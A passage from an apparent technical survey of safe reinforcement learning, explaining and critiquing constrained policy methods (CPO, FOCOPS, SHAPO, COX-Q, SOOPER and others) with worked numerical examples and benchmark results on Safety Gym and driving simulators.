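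In the two-route example, suppose the trust region lets p change by at most 0.1 per update. An agent at p = 0.3 moves to 0.4 and then to 0.5, where the cost constraint stops it. An agent at p = 0.8 has an expected cost of 0.16 and can only lower it to 0.14 in one update, so no allowed step satisfies the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as the trust region permits, regardless of reward. Two such steps bring p to 0.6, and the next ordinary update can reach 0.5.

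CPO also has a multiplier, but it computes a new value for each update. At p = 0.5, raising p adds 4 to the return for every 0.2 it adds to the cost, so the multiplier is immediately 4/0.2 = 20. This value doesn't depend on a running total, which was the cause of the lag.

CPO's theoretical guarantee is weak because it allows an update to exceed the budget by the same large term that appears in the bound for MICE. The guarantee also assumes that CPO solves its optimization problem exactly. In experiments with a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, CPO still kept the cost close to its limit, while a Lagrangian learner with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. Starting the Lagrangian learner's λ at 1,000 prevented violations by the point mass but could greatly reduce its return.

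In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues gave CPO a safety margin by adding to the true cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. They compared the two learners on this larger cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, the margin made up for almost all of CPO's errors, and CPO came close to the limit even without it. CPO's repeated violations in later Safety Gym tests suggest that the errors grow on harder tasks.

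### Simpler updates

In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) traced CPO's errors to three sources. CPO estimates costs from a limited number of runs, it replaces functions with linear and quadratic approximations, and it only approximates H⁻¹, because inverting a matrix with a row for every weight takes too much computation. These errors produce policies that exceed the cost limit, and CPO then uses samples on recovery steps that may not work.

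Their method, FOCOPS, first ignores the neural network and asks which probabilities would be best in each state. For a current policy within budget, this problem has a solution that they could write down:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp( ( A(s, a) − λ A_C(s, a) ) / T ).

The new policy raises the probability of actions with a high reward advantage and lowers it for actions with a high cost advantage. The temperature T determines how sharply these probabilities change. If an agent takes each of the two routes half the time, the short route has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.1, and the long route has advantages of -2 and -0.1. With T = 4, a λ of 10 raises the probability of the short route to 62 percent, a λ of 30 lowers it to 38 percent, and a λ of 20 leaves it unchanged.

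FOCOPS then uses ordinary gradient steps to train the network to match π*, skipping states in which the policy has already changed too much. It needs no matrix inversion or quadratic approximation, which makes it much easier to program. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms CPO on simulated locomotion tasks.

Computing the exact λ would require sums or integrals over all actions, so Zhang and colleagues keep T fixed and adjust λ with essentially the Lagrangian rule. This simplification brings back the running total, so FOCOPS can also lag behind the cost, although the limit on each policy change should reduce the swings.

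### Learning from a worsened policy

The methods so far compute their gradient at the current policy, as if the agent knew exactly how good that policy was. Early in training it has little evidence. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, make the update more pessimistic in three steps:

1. Compute the usual gradient of the objective.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that makes the objective worse, staying within a small KL divergence δ of the current policy.
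3. Compute a second gradient at this worse policy, and apply it to the original weights.

Mani and colleagues analyse what this does in a simple case, where the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the agent learns from one action at a time. If the action lies at distance r from the mean and has advantage A, the ordinary gradient has length |A| r. SHAPO's gradient has length

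|A| (r − ρ) exp( ( r² − (r − ρ)² ) / 2 ),  ρ = √(2δ),

when A is negative, and the same formula with r + ρ in place of r − ρ when A is positive. With δ = 0.005, the value in their illustration, a bad action three standard deviations from the mean counts 30 percent more than usual, and an equally rare good action counts 24 percent less. At one standard deviation, both change by only 1 percent. A rare mistake therefore pushes the policy harder than a rare success.

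This explanation may not account for much of the benefit in practice. The setting that most often worked best was δ = 0.0001, which is 50 times smaller, and there the rare bad action counts only about 4 percent more. In real training, the shift in step 2 also depends on a whole batch of actions, so it may not increase the weight of any particular rare action. When the objective combines reward and cost, a negative advantage can also mean only that an action earned less reward than expected, not that it was unsafe.

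Mani and colleagues also interpret the worsened policy statistically. If the weights were estimates from n independent samples, the worsened policy would be the most likely one at some low percentile of performance. A δ of 0.0001 corresponds to the 5th percentile when n is about 13,500. But if all 10 million steps of a training run counted as independent samples, the same δ would mean a policy 45 standard deviations below the mean. They acknowledge that n is hard to estimate and treat δ as a setting to tune.

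SHAPO was added to four existing methods: CPO, PID Lagrangian, CRPO (which switches between raising reward and lowering cost) and Sauté RL (which tells the policy how much of its budget remains). Two of the four tasks were Safety Gym's PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with a budget of 10. In the other two, an ant and a two-legged walker had to run fast without falling. Sauté RL could not be used on the running tasks, where the budget was zero, so there were 14 comparisons, with five training runs each.

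Mani and colleagues measured safety mainly by the cost rate over all of training in Safety Gym and the total number of falls in the running tasks. They report that SHAPO improved safety, reward or both across the tasks. Sauté RL already had the lowest cost rate on PointGoal1, and SHAPO lowered it further without reducing the return.

SHAPO also improved the worst runs for the ant, reducing the 95th percentile of cost per run. For the walker, this percentile stayed near 1, so at least about one run in twenty still ended in a fall, and the improvement appeared only at the 80th percentile.

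These comparisons slightly favored SHAPO, because Mani and colleagues tuned the settings it adds to the baselines but left the baselines' own settings fixed. Their other tests still support the basic idea. Training became safer when they perturbed only the policy, but not when they perturbed only the critic in the same way. The extra computation was modest, with a run on PointGoal1 taking 100 minutes instead of 85.

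SHAPO also reduced falls by the ant and the walker when combined with PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety cost, which suggests that it is not specifically a cost-guided method. A fall ends the run and stops the reward, so a method that gives weight to bad outcomes will avoid falls even without a safety cost. SHAPO brought little benefit on the half-cheetah, where a run continues whatever the robot does.

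### Scaling the reward by predicted cost

Another approach is to change the reward and leave the learning algorithm almost alone. In *Safety Modulation* (2025), Zhang and Guo multiply each reward by a factor that depends on C, the cost so far in the run plus the critic's prediction of the cost to come:

f = bᵈ / (bᵈ − 1) × ( 1 − b^(C − d) ).

With their settings, b = 3 and d = 25, the factor is 0.996 when C is 20, 0.67 when C is 24, and 0 when C is 25. Beyond the budget it falls steeply, reaching −8 when C is 27. So the agent receives nearly the full reward until it has almost used up its budget. The critic also enters the policy's gradient directly, so the policy learns which actions would lower the predicted cost.

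Multiplying the reward by a factor, unlike subtracting a penalty, can fail when the reward is negative or zero. When C is 27, a reward of 1 becomes −8, as intended, but a reward of −0.5 becomes +4, so an agent over budget would be rewarded for steps that the task penalises. A reward of zero stays at zero however dangerous the step is. The formula therefore suits tasks in which rewards are nearly always positive.

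The critic may also underestimate future cost. To stop it overestimating, Zhang and Guo add 0.1 times the square of its prediction to its training error. A critic that minimised this error exactly would output the usual target divided by 1.1. Since that target includes the next step's prediction, the shrinkage compounds, and a discount factor of 0.99 effectively becomes 0.99/1.1 = 0.9. For a steady cost of 0.1 per step, the correct discounted prediction is 10, but this critic would predict about 0.9. The factor still responds to the cost so far, which is measured, but it does so late in the run.

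Zhang and Guo tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks, with only three training runs on each. The method's average cost stayed close to the budget of 25, and it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which was about as safe. CPO went well over budget. The method deliberately permits extra cost at the start, lowering the budget from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. With the budget fixed at 25, the agent earned much less reward on the harder of the two tasks where they tried it.

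### Mutating the policy

*Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) introduces Safety-Oriented Search, which combines gradient training with evolutionary search. Gradient methods change the policy in one direction at a time, while an evolutionary search tries several altered copies and keeps the best. In Safety-Oriented Search, PPO trains the policy for reward alone, and the evolutionary search runs periodically to find a safer version.

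Random changes to a network's weights can ruin its behaviour, because some weights affect the output far more than others. The search therefore stores the unsafe states that the agent has visited and measures how strongly each weight affects the policy's actions there. It then divides each weight's random noise by this sensitivity. A weight with a sensitivity of 0.1 gets ten times as much noise as one with a sensitivity of 1, so both shift the actions in unsafe states by about the same amount. The changes have no preferred direction, so a mutated copy is as likely to be worse as better, and any gain in safety has to come from selection.

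The program runs every copy in a simulator and keeps those whose return is at least as high as the original's and whose cost is no higher. Among these and the original, it picks the one that least often breaks three rules. One rule is to turn or back away when a hazard is too close in front. The program estimates how often a policy breaks the rules by sampling states. This estimate is a forerunner of the violation metric in the 2023 work on task-level properties. Formal verification would have lengthened a training run from a couple of hours to more than 48.

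On Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs per method, the search earned about as much reward as plain PPO and ended with a cost similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. Mutations based on arbitrary states instead of unsafe ones led to lower reward and higher cost than plain PPO, so the stored unsafe states mattered. But every mutated copy has to act before anyone knows whether it is safe, so Marchesini and colleagues assume access to a simulator. On a real robot, the search itself could cause accidents.

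### Results on Safety Gym

Most of these comparisons use Safety Gym. Its robots range from a simple point to a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and they have to reach a goal, press a button or push an object. Each run lasts 1,000 steps. Hazards lie in random places and add to the cost on contact, often without slowing the robot down. The shortest path often leads through a hazard, so reward and safety conflict.

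In the first results, from Ray, Achiam and Amodei in 2019, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, according to Stooke and colleagues. In experiments by Marchesini and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most reliably, but it often learned to stand still or drive in circles. CPO earned more reward because it failed to meet the limit.

*Saute RL* recorded costs during training, including the worst runs, on a task in which a car had to reach a goal:

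| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first three constrained methods were only slightly safer than an agent with no constraint. PID control had the lowest mean cost of the three but the highest 99th percentile cost, so damping the average cost did not prevent very bad runs. Unlike those three, Sauté RL aims to keep every run within budget, not just the average.

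Papers in 2026 still usually compare against these older methods. SHAPO's four baselines date from 2017 to 2022, and Sauté RL was the safest of them on PointGoal1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's trust region, and *CSPO* (2026) includes CPO among its baselines, alongside Lagrangian and penalty methods. On Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the off-policy methods SAC-Lag and WCSAC finished training with safety costs above the limit in the 2024 tests described earlier. MICE did better in 2025, particularly on tasks with a speed limit.

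These results do not support an overall ranking of the methods. SHAPO's tests used a budget of 10, while others used 25, and Marchesini and colleagues set the budget for the constrained methods to the cost their own search had reached. Some papers report the safety cost of the final policy, while others report it over the whole training run.

### How updates affect exploration

All of these methods use cost to update the policy. During a run, the agent draws its actions from its current policy, so cost affects exploration only after an update, when the new policy gathers the next batch of data. Zhang and Guo's agent, for example, collects 30,000 steps, or 30 full runs, between rounds of updates, so a collision in the first run cannot change the agent's behaviour in the other 29.

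Even a well-adjusted policy still takes some dangerous actions. In the two-route example, λ peaks at update 18, when the agent still takes the short route 43 percent of the time. If actions are drawn from a normal distribution, about 80 in 30,000 fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the agent executes them whatever the critic predicts. COX-Q, by contrast, uses predicted cost to adjust the exploratory action itself.

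The indirect effect can also be too strong. By update 25, p has fallen to zero, and the agent no longer gathers data about the ledge. In the table, p recovers as λ falls only because the example assumes that the agent knows the short route's return and cost. An on-policy learner would have almost no samples from which to relearn them. The robots that stood still or drove in circles may have had this problem, since an agent that avoids hazards by not moving seldom learns what return it could get by moving safely. Zhang and Guo's looser early budget addresses this problem but allows more violations.

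λ can also be too low when an agent learns a new skill. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, an ant trained with the Lagrangian method kept roughly within its cost limit for about 350 updates. During that time, λ reflected the costs of an ant that could barely move. When the ant then learned to run, its cost rose sharply, faster than λ could adjust.

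## Choosing exploratory actions within a cost budget

An off-policy agent can learn a safe policy from data it gathered unsafely. It trains a target policy for deployment, but a separate exploration policy chooses its actions during training. The exploration policy may be the target policy with added noise, as in DDPG, or it may favour unfamiliar actions. In a Lagrangian method, the penalty applies only to the target policy and λ is updated using that policy's predicted cost, so accidents during exploration affect learning only as data for the critic.

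Suppose a robot drives beside a ledge. Under its target policy, it aims for a line 60 cm from the edge with a standard deviation of 20 cm, so it goes over about once in 740 attempts. If it aims 40 cm closer during exploration, with the same spread, it goes over on 16 percent of attempts. These accidents may even make the target policy safer, because the critic learns from them where the edge is, but a test of the target policy would not count them.

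On-policy agents don't have this gap because they gather data with the policy they are training. The cost they incur while learning is therefore the same cost that their updates try to reduce. They can still exceed the cost limit, as CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian do early in training. This contradicts the claim by Li and colleagues, who developed the off-policy algorithm COX-Q, that the lack of a gap makes on-policy methods naturally respect the limit during data collection.

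### Screening proposed actions

Early methods used a critic to check each action before the agent took it. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic to predict the discounted probability of a later failure, such as a fall. At each step, their agent samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose predicted risk is above a threshold ε. It then picks one of the rest, favouring those more likely under the policy. If every action is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

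The agent first practises on an easier task where failures are acceptable, so that the critic has failures to learn from. During practice it prefers actions just below the threshold, which give the most information about where danger begins. Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic only on runs with screened actions. If they had included the early random behaviour, the critic would have rated a careful step near a ledge as dangerous merely because the random steps after it led to a fall.

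SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5 percent of runs while learning to walk at 0.4. Without the safety critic, it fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with lava pits on both sides of a narrow bridge, SQRL's failure rate was 1 percent. The agent went around the pits when ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when ε was 0.2. With SQRL, a robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often than with any other method tested, but an agent without the safety critic became better at the rotation.

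The theoretical guarantee assumes that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet in the new task, and that every safe state has a safe action. Srinivasan and colleagues state that they did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments, so the low failure rates are empirical results. The rates also exclude failures during practice.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did without the practice phase and instead made the critic overestimate risk. Their training objective raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy proposes and lowers it for actions in the stored data. An action that the policy favours but has seldom tried therefore looks riskier than the data alone would suggest. The threshold depends on recent experience:

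ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the acceptable probability of failure per run and V is the recent failure rate. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, an agent that has not failed recently accepts a predicted risk of at most 0.0003. If more than 3 percent of recent runs failed, the threshold is negative and practically nothing passes. The agent then takes the least risky of 100 sampled actions.

In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this method reduced failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Averages are over four repetitions. Failures still occurred with χ set to zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The average failure rate fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

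A strict threshold also restricts what the agent can learn. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), loose thresholds on a cart-pole task let the agent cover more of the state space, but with catastrophic results for safety during exploration. Screening can only reject dangerous proposals, not identify which of the remaining actions are worth trying.

### Optimistic exploration

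In optimistic exploration, the agent estimates how good each action could plausibly be and favours those with the highest estimates. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) adapts this approach to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that draws its actions from a normal distribution. Like TD3, SAC uses the lower of two reward critics' estimates, which steers the agent away from actions it knows little about. SAC's random noise is also equally likely to push an action in either of two opposite directions, although recent policies have probably already explored one of them.

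Ciosek and colleagues use disagreement between the critics as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their optimistic estimate is the mean of the two predictions plus β times their standard deviation, which for two critics is half the difference between the predictions. Suppose the critics predict returns of 4 and 6 for one action and 5.2 and 5.2 for another. SAC's cautious estimates are 4 and 5.2, so the target policy moves towards the second action. With β = 2, the optimistic estimates are 7 and 5.2, so the exploration policy moves towards the first.

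The exploration policy has the same covariance Σ as the target policy, but its mean moves along the gradient g of the optimistic estimate:

μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg).

Here μ_T and μ_E are the mean actions of the target and exploration policies, and δ limits the KL divergence between the policies. With a single action dimension, the shift between the means is √(2δ) standard deviations. At δ = 2 this is two standard deviations, a shift that raised the robot's accident rate from 0.1 to 16 percent in the ledge example.

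Optimism affects only the choice of exploratory actions, while the critics and the target policy still learn from the cautious estimate. On a simulated humanoid, the method reached an average return of 5,033, compared with 4,586 for SAC. Ciosek and colleagues also tried the same shift with the cautious estimate instead of the optimistic one. Optimism made a clear difference on the humanoid but little or none on the other robots.

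They argue that the KL limit makes catastrophic actions less likely, but it only keeps the agent close to its target policy, whether or not that policy is safe. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes the limit and instead corrects the target policy's training for the difference between it and the exploration policy. This addresses the stability of learning, but it doesn't prevent the agent from taking a dangerous action when that action looks most promising.

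### Optimism about cost

Critics can also disagree about cost, and an algorithm can use the disagreement in either direction. In CAL, the algorithm that Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the target policy learns from a high estimate of cost, the mean of several critics plus k standard deviations. CAL also adjusts the penalty weight as soon as the predicted cost departs from the budget:

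λ̃ = max( 0, λ + κ ( Q̂_C − d ) ),

where Q̂_C is the average high estimate and κ is a constant. If λ = 20, κ = 10 and d = 10, a predicted cost of 12 raises the weight to 40 and a predicted cost of 9 lowers it to 10. This works like the proportional term in PID Lagrangian, but with a prediction in place of a measured cost.

CAL makes data collection safer by making the target policy more cautious, and it doesn't add optimistic exploration. On Safety Gym and on running tasks with a speed limit, it outperformed three other off-policy methods and violated the constraint much less during training than on-policy methods did. Wu and colleagues also tested it on an advertising platform, where each bidding policy had to run for a week without updates. In the fourth week, CAL's bids violated the advertisers' targets for return on investment at a rate of 17.3 percent, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent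 for four other methods. CAL's bids also brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worried that such caution could prevent an agent from finding a good safe policy. Their algorithm, ORAC, is built on WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst runs. ORAC explores in the direction that increases

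(highest plausible return) − λ̄ × (lowest plausible tail cost).

The weight λ̄ rises when the low estimate of tail cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. Suppose two cost critics predict 4 and 12 for an unfamiliar action, with mean 8 and standard deviation 4. With k = 0.5, CAL would add half a standard deviation and use a cost of 10. ORAC would subtract one standard deviation and use 4. If both critics predicted 7 for a familiar action, ORAC would assign the unfamiliar action a lower cost than the familiar one, although its mean predicted cost is higher.

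McCarthy and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a maze that has two routes. The short route costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long route always costs 4. With a budget of 5 and a 10 percent chance of a guard, the short route has an average cost of 3.8 and satisfies the constraint of an ordinary CMDP. An agent that must keep the average cost of the worst 5 percent of runs within the budget has to take the long route. WCSAC learned to do so in only three of ten training runs, because its cautious exploration often left it taking neither route. ORAC succeeded in eight. With a 15 percent chance of a guard, WCSAC succeeded in six runs and ORAC in ten. McCarthy and colleagues also placed a small reward along the long route to encourage exploration there, so optimism did not solve the problem alone.

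The improvement was smaller on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 10. When both methods limited the average cost of the worst half of runs, ORAC's return on the easier task was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8. On the harder task, ORAC kept that average cost within the budget at 9.6 while WCSAC exceeded the budget at 11.9, but ORAC's return was slightly lower. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. ORAC also earned more reward than WCSAC in a simulation of a building that had to store energy for power cuts, and both stayed within the cost limit.

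ORAC's exploration has no upper limit on cost. A high enough predicted return can outweigh any predicted cost, and the shift away from the target policy starts large, at four standard deviations by the paper's formula, and shrinks to zero over training. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC aims for safety at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. Their scores come from evaluation runs, so they exclude the cost of exploratory steps.

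### A direction that worsens neither objective

COX-Q adds the missing limit. It first chooses the direction of the exploratory shift, then its length. Both choices depend on whether the cost critics' mean prediction for the target policy's action is within the budget.

Within the budget, the agent moves in the direction that most increases the optimistic return. (The pseudocode differs from the text here and also subtracts the cost gradient.) Above the budget, it starts from the combined direction

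g = g_r − λ g_c,

where g_r is the gradient of the high estimate of return and g_c the gradient of the low estimate of cost, both with respect to the action. If λ is too low for the current state, g can lead further into danger. If λ is too high, the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

Li and colleagues therefore require a direction that neither lowers the estimated return nor raises the estimated cost:

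g_rᵀ Σ g* ≥ 0 and g_cᵀ Σ g* ≤ 0.

Among the directions that satisfy both conditions, the agent uses the one closest to g. The covariance Σ appears because the action shifts in proportion to Σg*. The agent therefore moves further in the dimensions where its policy varies more.

Suppose the robot is already too close to the ledge. Its action has two parts, movement towards the ledge and movement forwards, each with a variance of 1. Each unit of movement towards the ledge raises the estimated return by 2 and the estimated cost by 1. Each unit of movement forwards raises the estimated return by 1 and leaves the estimated cost unchanged. The table gives each direction as (towards the ledge, forwards).

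| λ | Combined direction | Conflict | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | cost rises | (0, 1) |
| 2.2 | (−0.2, 1) | none | (−0.2, 1) |
| 5 | (−3, 1) | return falls | (−1, 2) |

With λ = 0.5, the correction removes the movement towards the ledge and the robot goes straight ahead. With λ = 5, the robot still moves away from the ledge, but it also moves forwards enough to keep the estimated return constant. Only values of λ between 2 and 2.5 need no correction in this state.

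The calculation is a projection. If g would raise the cost, the agent subtracts the part of g that lies along g_c:

g* = g − ( gᵀΣg_c / g_cᵀΣg_c ) g_c.

If g would lower the return, it does the same with g_r. Li and colleagues also derive a formula for the case in which g would both lower the return and raise the cost, but that case can't arise because g increases the return minus λ times the cost.

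### A step that stops at the budget

The agent next decides how far to move. Let r be the spare budget, d minus the mean predicted cost, and let s be the rise in that prediction per unit of step. If η is the longest step that the KL limit allows, COX-Q uses the step

- η if s < 0,
- the smaller of η and r/s if s > 0 and r ≥ 0,
- 0 otherwise.

Suppose the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 8, and the predicted cost rises by 4 per unit of step. Then r/s = (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5, so the agent shortens a full step of 1 to 0.5, where the predicted cost reaches exactly 10. If the predicted cost were already 11, the agent would not move in that direction and would explore only with the target policy's own randomness. The agent takes the full step whenever the step lowers the predicted cost.

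The step rule uses the critics' mean prediction, while the choice of direction uses their low estimate. With unfamiliar actions, a direction may look harmless by the low estimate but still raise the mean, in which case the step rule shortens or cancels the movement.

The rule limits the predicted cost of a single decision, which is weaker than limiting the total cost of the run. The prediction assumes that the agent will follow its target policy after this step, but the agent will shift its next action too. The prediction also leaves out costs already incurred, so an agent that has used 9 of a budget of 10 may still choose an action with a predicted cost of 10. Sauté RL would discourage this because it tracks the remaining budget. When the mean action lies exactly at the limit, random noise gives about half of the sampled actions a predicted cost above it.

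A second control uses measured costs to compensate for such errors. The agent compares the average cost of its recent steps with the budget and adjusts δ to allow larger shifts when the average is under budget and smaller ones when it is over. (The printed formula does the reverse because of a sign error, but the surrounding explanation makes the intention clear.) The control also helps keep the agent from jumping back and forth near the best action. The gradient there is close to zero and keeps changing sign, but the formula for the shift rescales even a tiny gradient to full length.

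Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q doesn't effectively control safety cost during data collection while its critics' cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

### Running and driving

On the running tasks, four simulated robots incurred a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit. Li and colleagues trained each method ten times. COX-Q earned high returns, and its training cost stayed near the cost limit from the middle of training onward, while the other off-policy methods incurred higher training costs on at least one robot. The paper gives the cost limit as 5 per run in the main text but 25 in the appendix, so it is unclear how strict the test was. None of the other methods made the humanoid run fast enough to reach the speed limit, so the humanoid task did not test whether they could satisfy the constraint.

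Li and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of COX-Q's exploration rule from that of its quantile critics. They compared the full algorithm with a version that had the same critics but no optimistic exploration, and with another that explored as ORAC does. All three achieved higher returns than the other methods on the four tasks tested, so the critics account for most of the gain in return. On the running tasks, both forms of optimistic exploration raised the training cost, but COX-Q kept it within the budget.

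The driving tests used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent. The agent had to overtake a slow vehicle, or turn left at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. Collisions, leaving the road and serious traffic violations each had a cost of 10. The costs were equal because, in earlier trials where leaving the road had a lower cost, the agent learned to drive off the road to avoid collisions. In the table, unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road during 512,000 training steps. The other figures come from 2,000 test runs, and a timeout means the vehicle failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

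| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
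| | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q had between a third and about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC. This ORAC agent used the same type of critics as COX-Q, so the difference mainly reflects the exploration rule. In the overtaking test, the two had almost equal numbers of collisions, but ORAC's vehicle timed out in 44 percent of runs. Among runs that did not time out, ORAC's vehicle collided in 8.7 percent and COX-Q's in 5.0 percent.

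CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios, but it had more test collisions than COX-Q, nearly twice as many in overtaking and at the intersection. COX-Q's exploration seems to cause more accidents during training but make the trained policy safer. However, the two algorithms also have different critics, so exploration may not explain the difference. Li and colleagues also ran CAL with one update per environment step instead of the 20 used in its original experiments. They argue that the higher rate makes CAL overcautious when costs are sparse.

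These results come from one training run per method and scenario, all with the same random seed. The 2,000 test runs measure each trained policy accurately, but not how much the results would vary if training were repeated. ORAC's 887 timeouts in overtaking, compared with 12 and 86 in the other scenarios, could be the result of one unlucky training run.

The driving tests also provide little evidence about the step that stops at the budget. Li and colleagues set the limit at 0.01, which allows one accident per thousand runs, so that the agent would almost always exceed it and the choice of direction would matter more. They turned off the adjustment of δ, which would have reduced the exploratory shift to zero. None of the trained policies met this limit. COX-Q came closest at the intersection, with 14 collisions or departures from the road in 2,000 runs (seven per thousand).

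### When costs are sparse

On five Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a budget of 10, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, and its training cost eventually settled below the budget. The exploration rule contributed little to this result. In the ablation on these tasks, versions using COX-Q's exploration, ORAC's exploration, or no optimistic exploration performed about equally well.

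One reason is that return and cost seldom conflicted. The obstacles are far enough apart that most actions affect only one of the two. During the first 200,000 steps, the agent had to correct a conflict less than 10 percent of the time, and less than 2 percent of the time on the object-pushing task. Without a conflict, COX-Q and ORAC explore in nearly the same way.

The other reason is that the critics underestimated cost early in training, when violations were most common. Suppose the true cost of the target policy's action is 12, the budget is 10 and the critics predict 8. COX-Q then treats the state as safe and moves towards higher reward until the predicted cost reaches 10, even though the true cost was already over the budget. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with CAL on a button-pressing task with sparse costs, where even its deliberately high estimate was not above the true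 cost early in training.

Li and colleagues conclude that in such tasks the cost estimate is a bigger bottleneck than the exploration rule. They suggest replaying rare costly steps more often, so that the critic learns more from each one. They also warn that disagreement between their critics may be a poor measure of uncertainty. The critics learn from highly correlated updates, so they can predict similar wrong costs for an action the agent has never tried.

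## Fallback policies and safety guarantees during learning

COX-Q's critics underestimated cost most when they had little data, and no rule for choosing actions can fully make up for missing knowledge. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, left and right, and one is harmless while the other causes a crash. They look alike, so the agent can't tell which is which until it acts. A rule that picks left with probability p crashes with probability p if left is unsafe and 1 − p if right is unsafe. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so every rule fails at least half the time in one of the two cases.

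### What the agent has to know

A third action that the agent knows to be safe removes the danger, but an agent that always takes it learns nothing about the other two. To learn safely, the agent also needs a way to infer something about untried actions from those it has tried. For example, if a slightly sharper turn always has only a slightly different effect, a car can increase its steering angle in small steps and predict each result from the last. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safe exploration without such prior knowledge ill-posed, because no policy could be certified as safe.

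A budget for expected cost allows slightly more exploration. If a crash costs at most 100, the known action costs nothing and the budget is 10, the agent can try left one time in ten. Its expected cost is then at most 10, even if left always causes a crash. But the agent has to know the safe action and the maximum cost beforehand. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) similarly assume that the agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the budget. They consider a known safe policy necessary because the constraint has to hold in every episode, including the first.

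### Switching before the budget runs out

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a fallback policy, which engineers train beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data. During an episode the agent follows the policy it is learning, but it tests every proposed action first. Let C be the discounted cost already paid at step t. The agent computes

Φ = C + γᵗ Q_F(s, a),

where Q_F(s, a) is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy. If Φ is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback policy. Suppose it has paid 6, γᵗ is 0.9 and the forecast is 5. Then Φ = 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5, and with a budget of 10 the agent switches.

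Unlike COX-Q's step rule, this test counts the safety cost already accumulated. It checks whether the agent can take one more step and still get out of the resulting state without exceeding the budget. The agent may therefore enter states that the fallback policy would have avoided, provided the fallback policy can leave them at little additional safety cost.

To make the forecast, the agent learns a model that predicts the next state and gives the uncertainty u(s, a) of each prediction. The most direct way to be pessimistic would be to search for the worst environment that is consistent with the data, but this search is intractable. Wendl and colleagues instead simulate the fallback policy in the average model and add a charge for uncertainty to the cost of every step:

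Q_F(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵏ ( c(sₖ, aₖ) + w u(sₖ, aₖ) ) ].

The weight w sets the size of the charge. In the example, suppose the charges make up 1.5 of the forecast of 5. If new data reduce them to 0.5, the forecast falls to 4 and Φ to 9.6, so the agent may now take the action. New data thus widen the range of permitted behaviour without changing the budget.

### Practising in the learned model

The agent trains its policy on rollouts simulated in the learned model, where accidents do no harm. In these rollouts, it earns extra reward for uncertainty, calculated from the same u(s, a) as the charge. The charge limits how far the agent may go, and the extra reward encourages it to explore the least familiar states within that limit. The data it gathers there lower the charge, which extends the limit. An agent that pursued only the task's reward might never collect these data, because the best route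 could begin in an area where the model predicts little reward.

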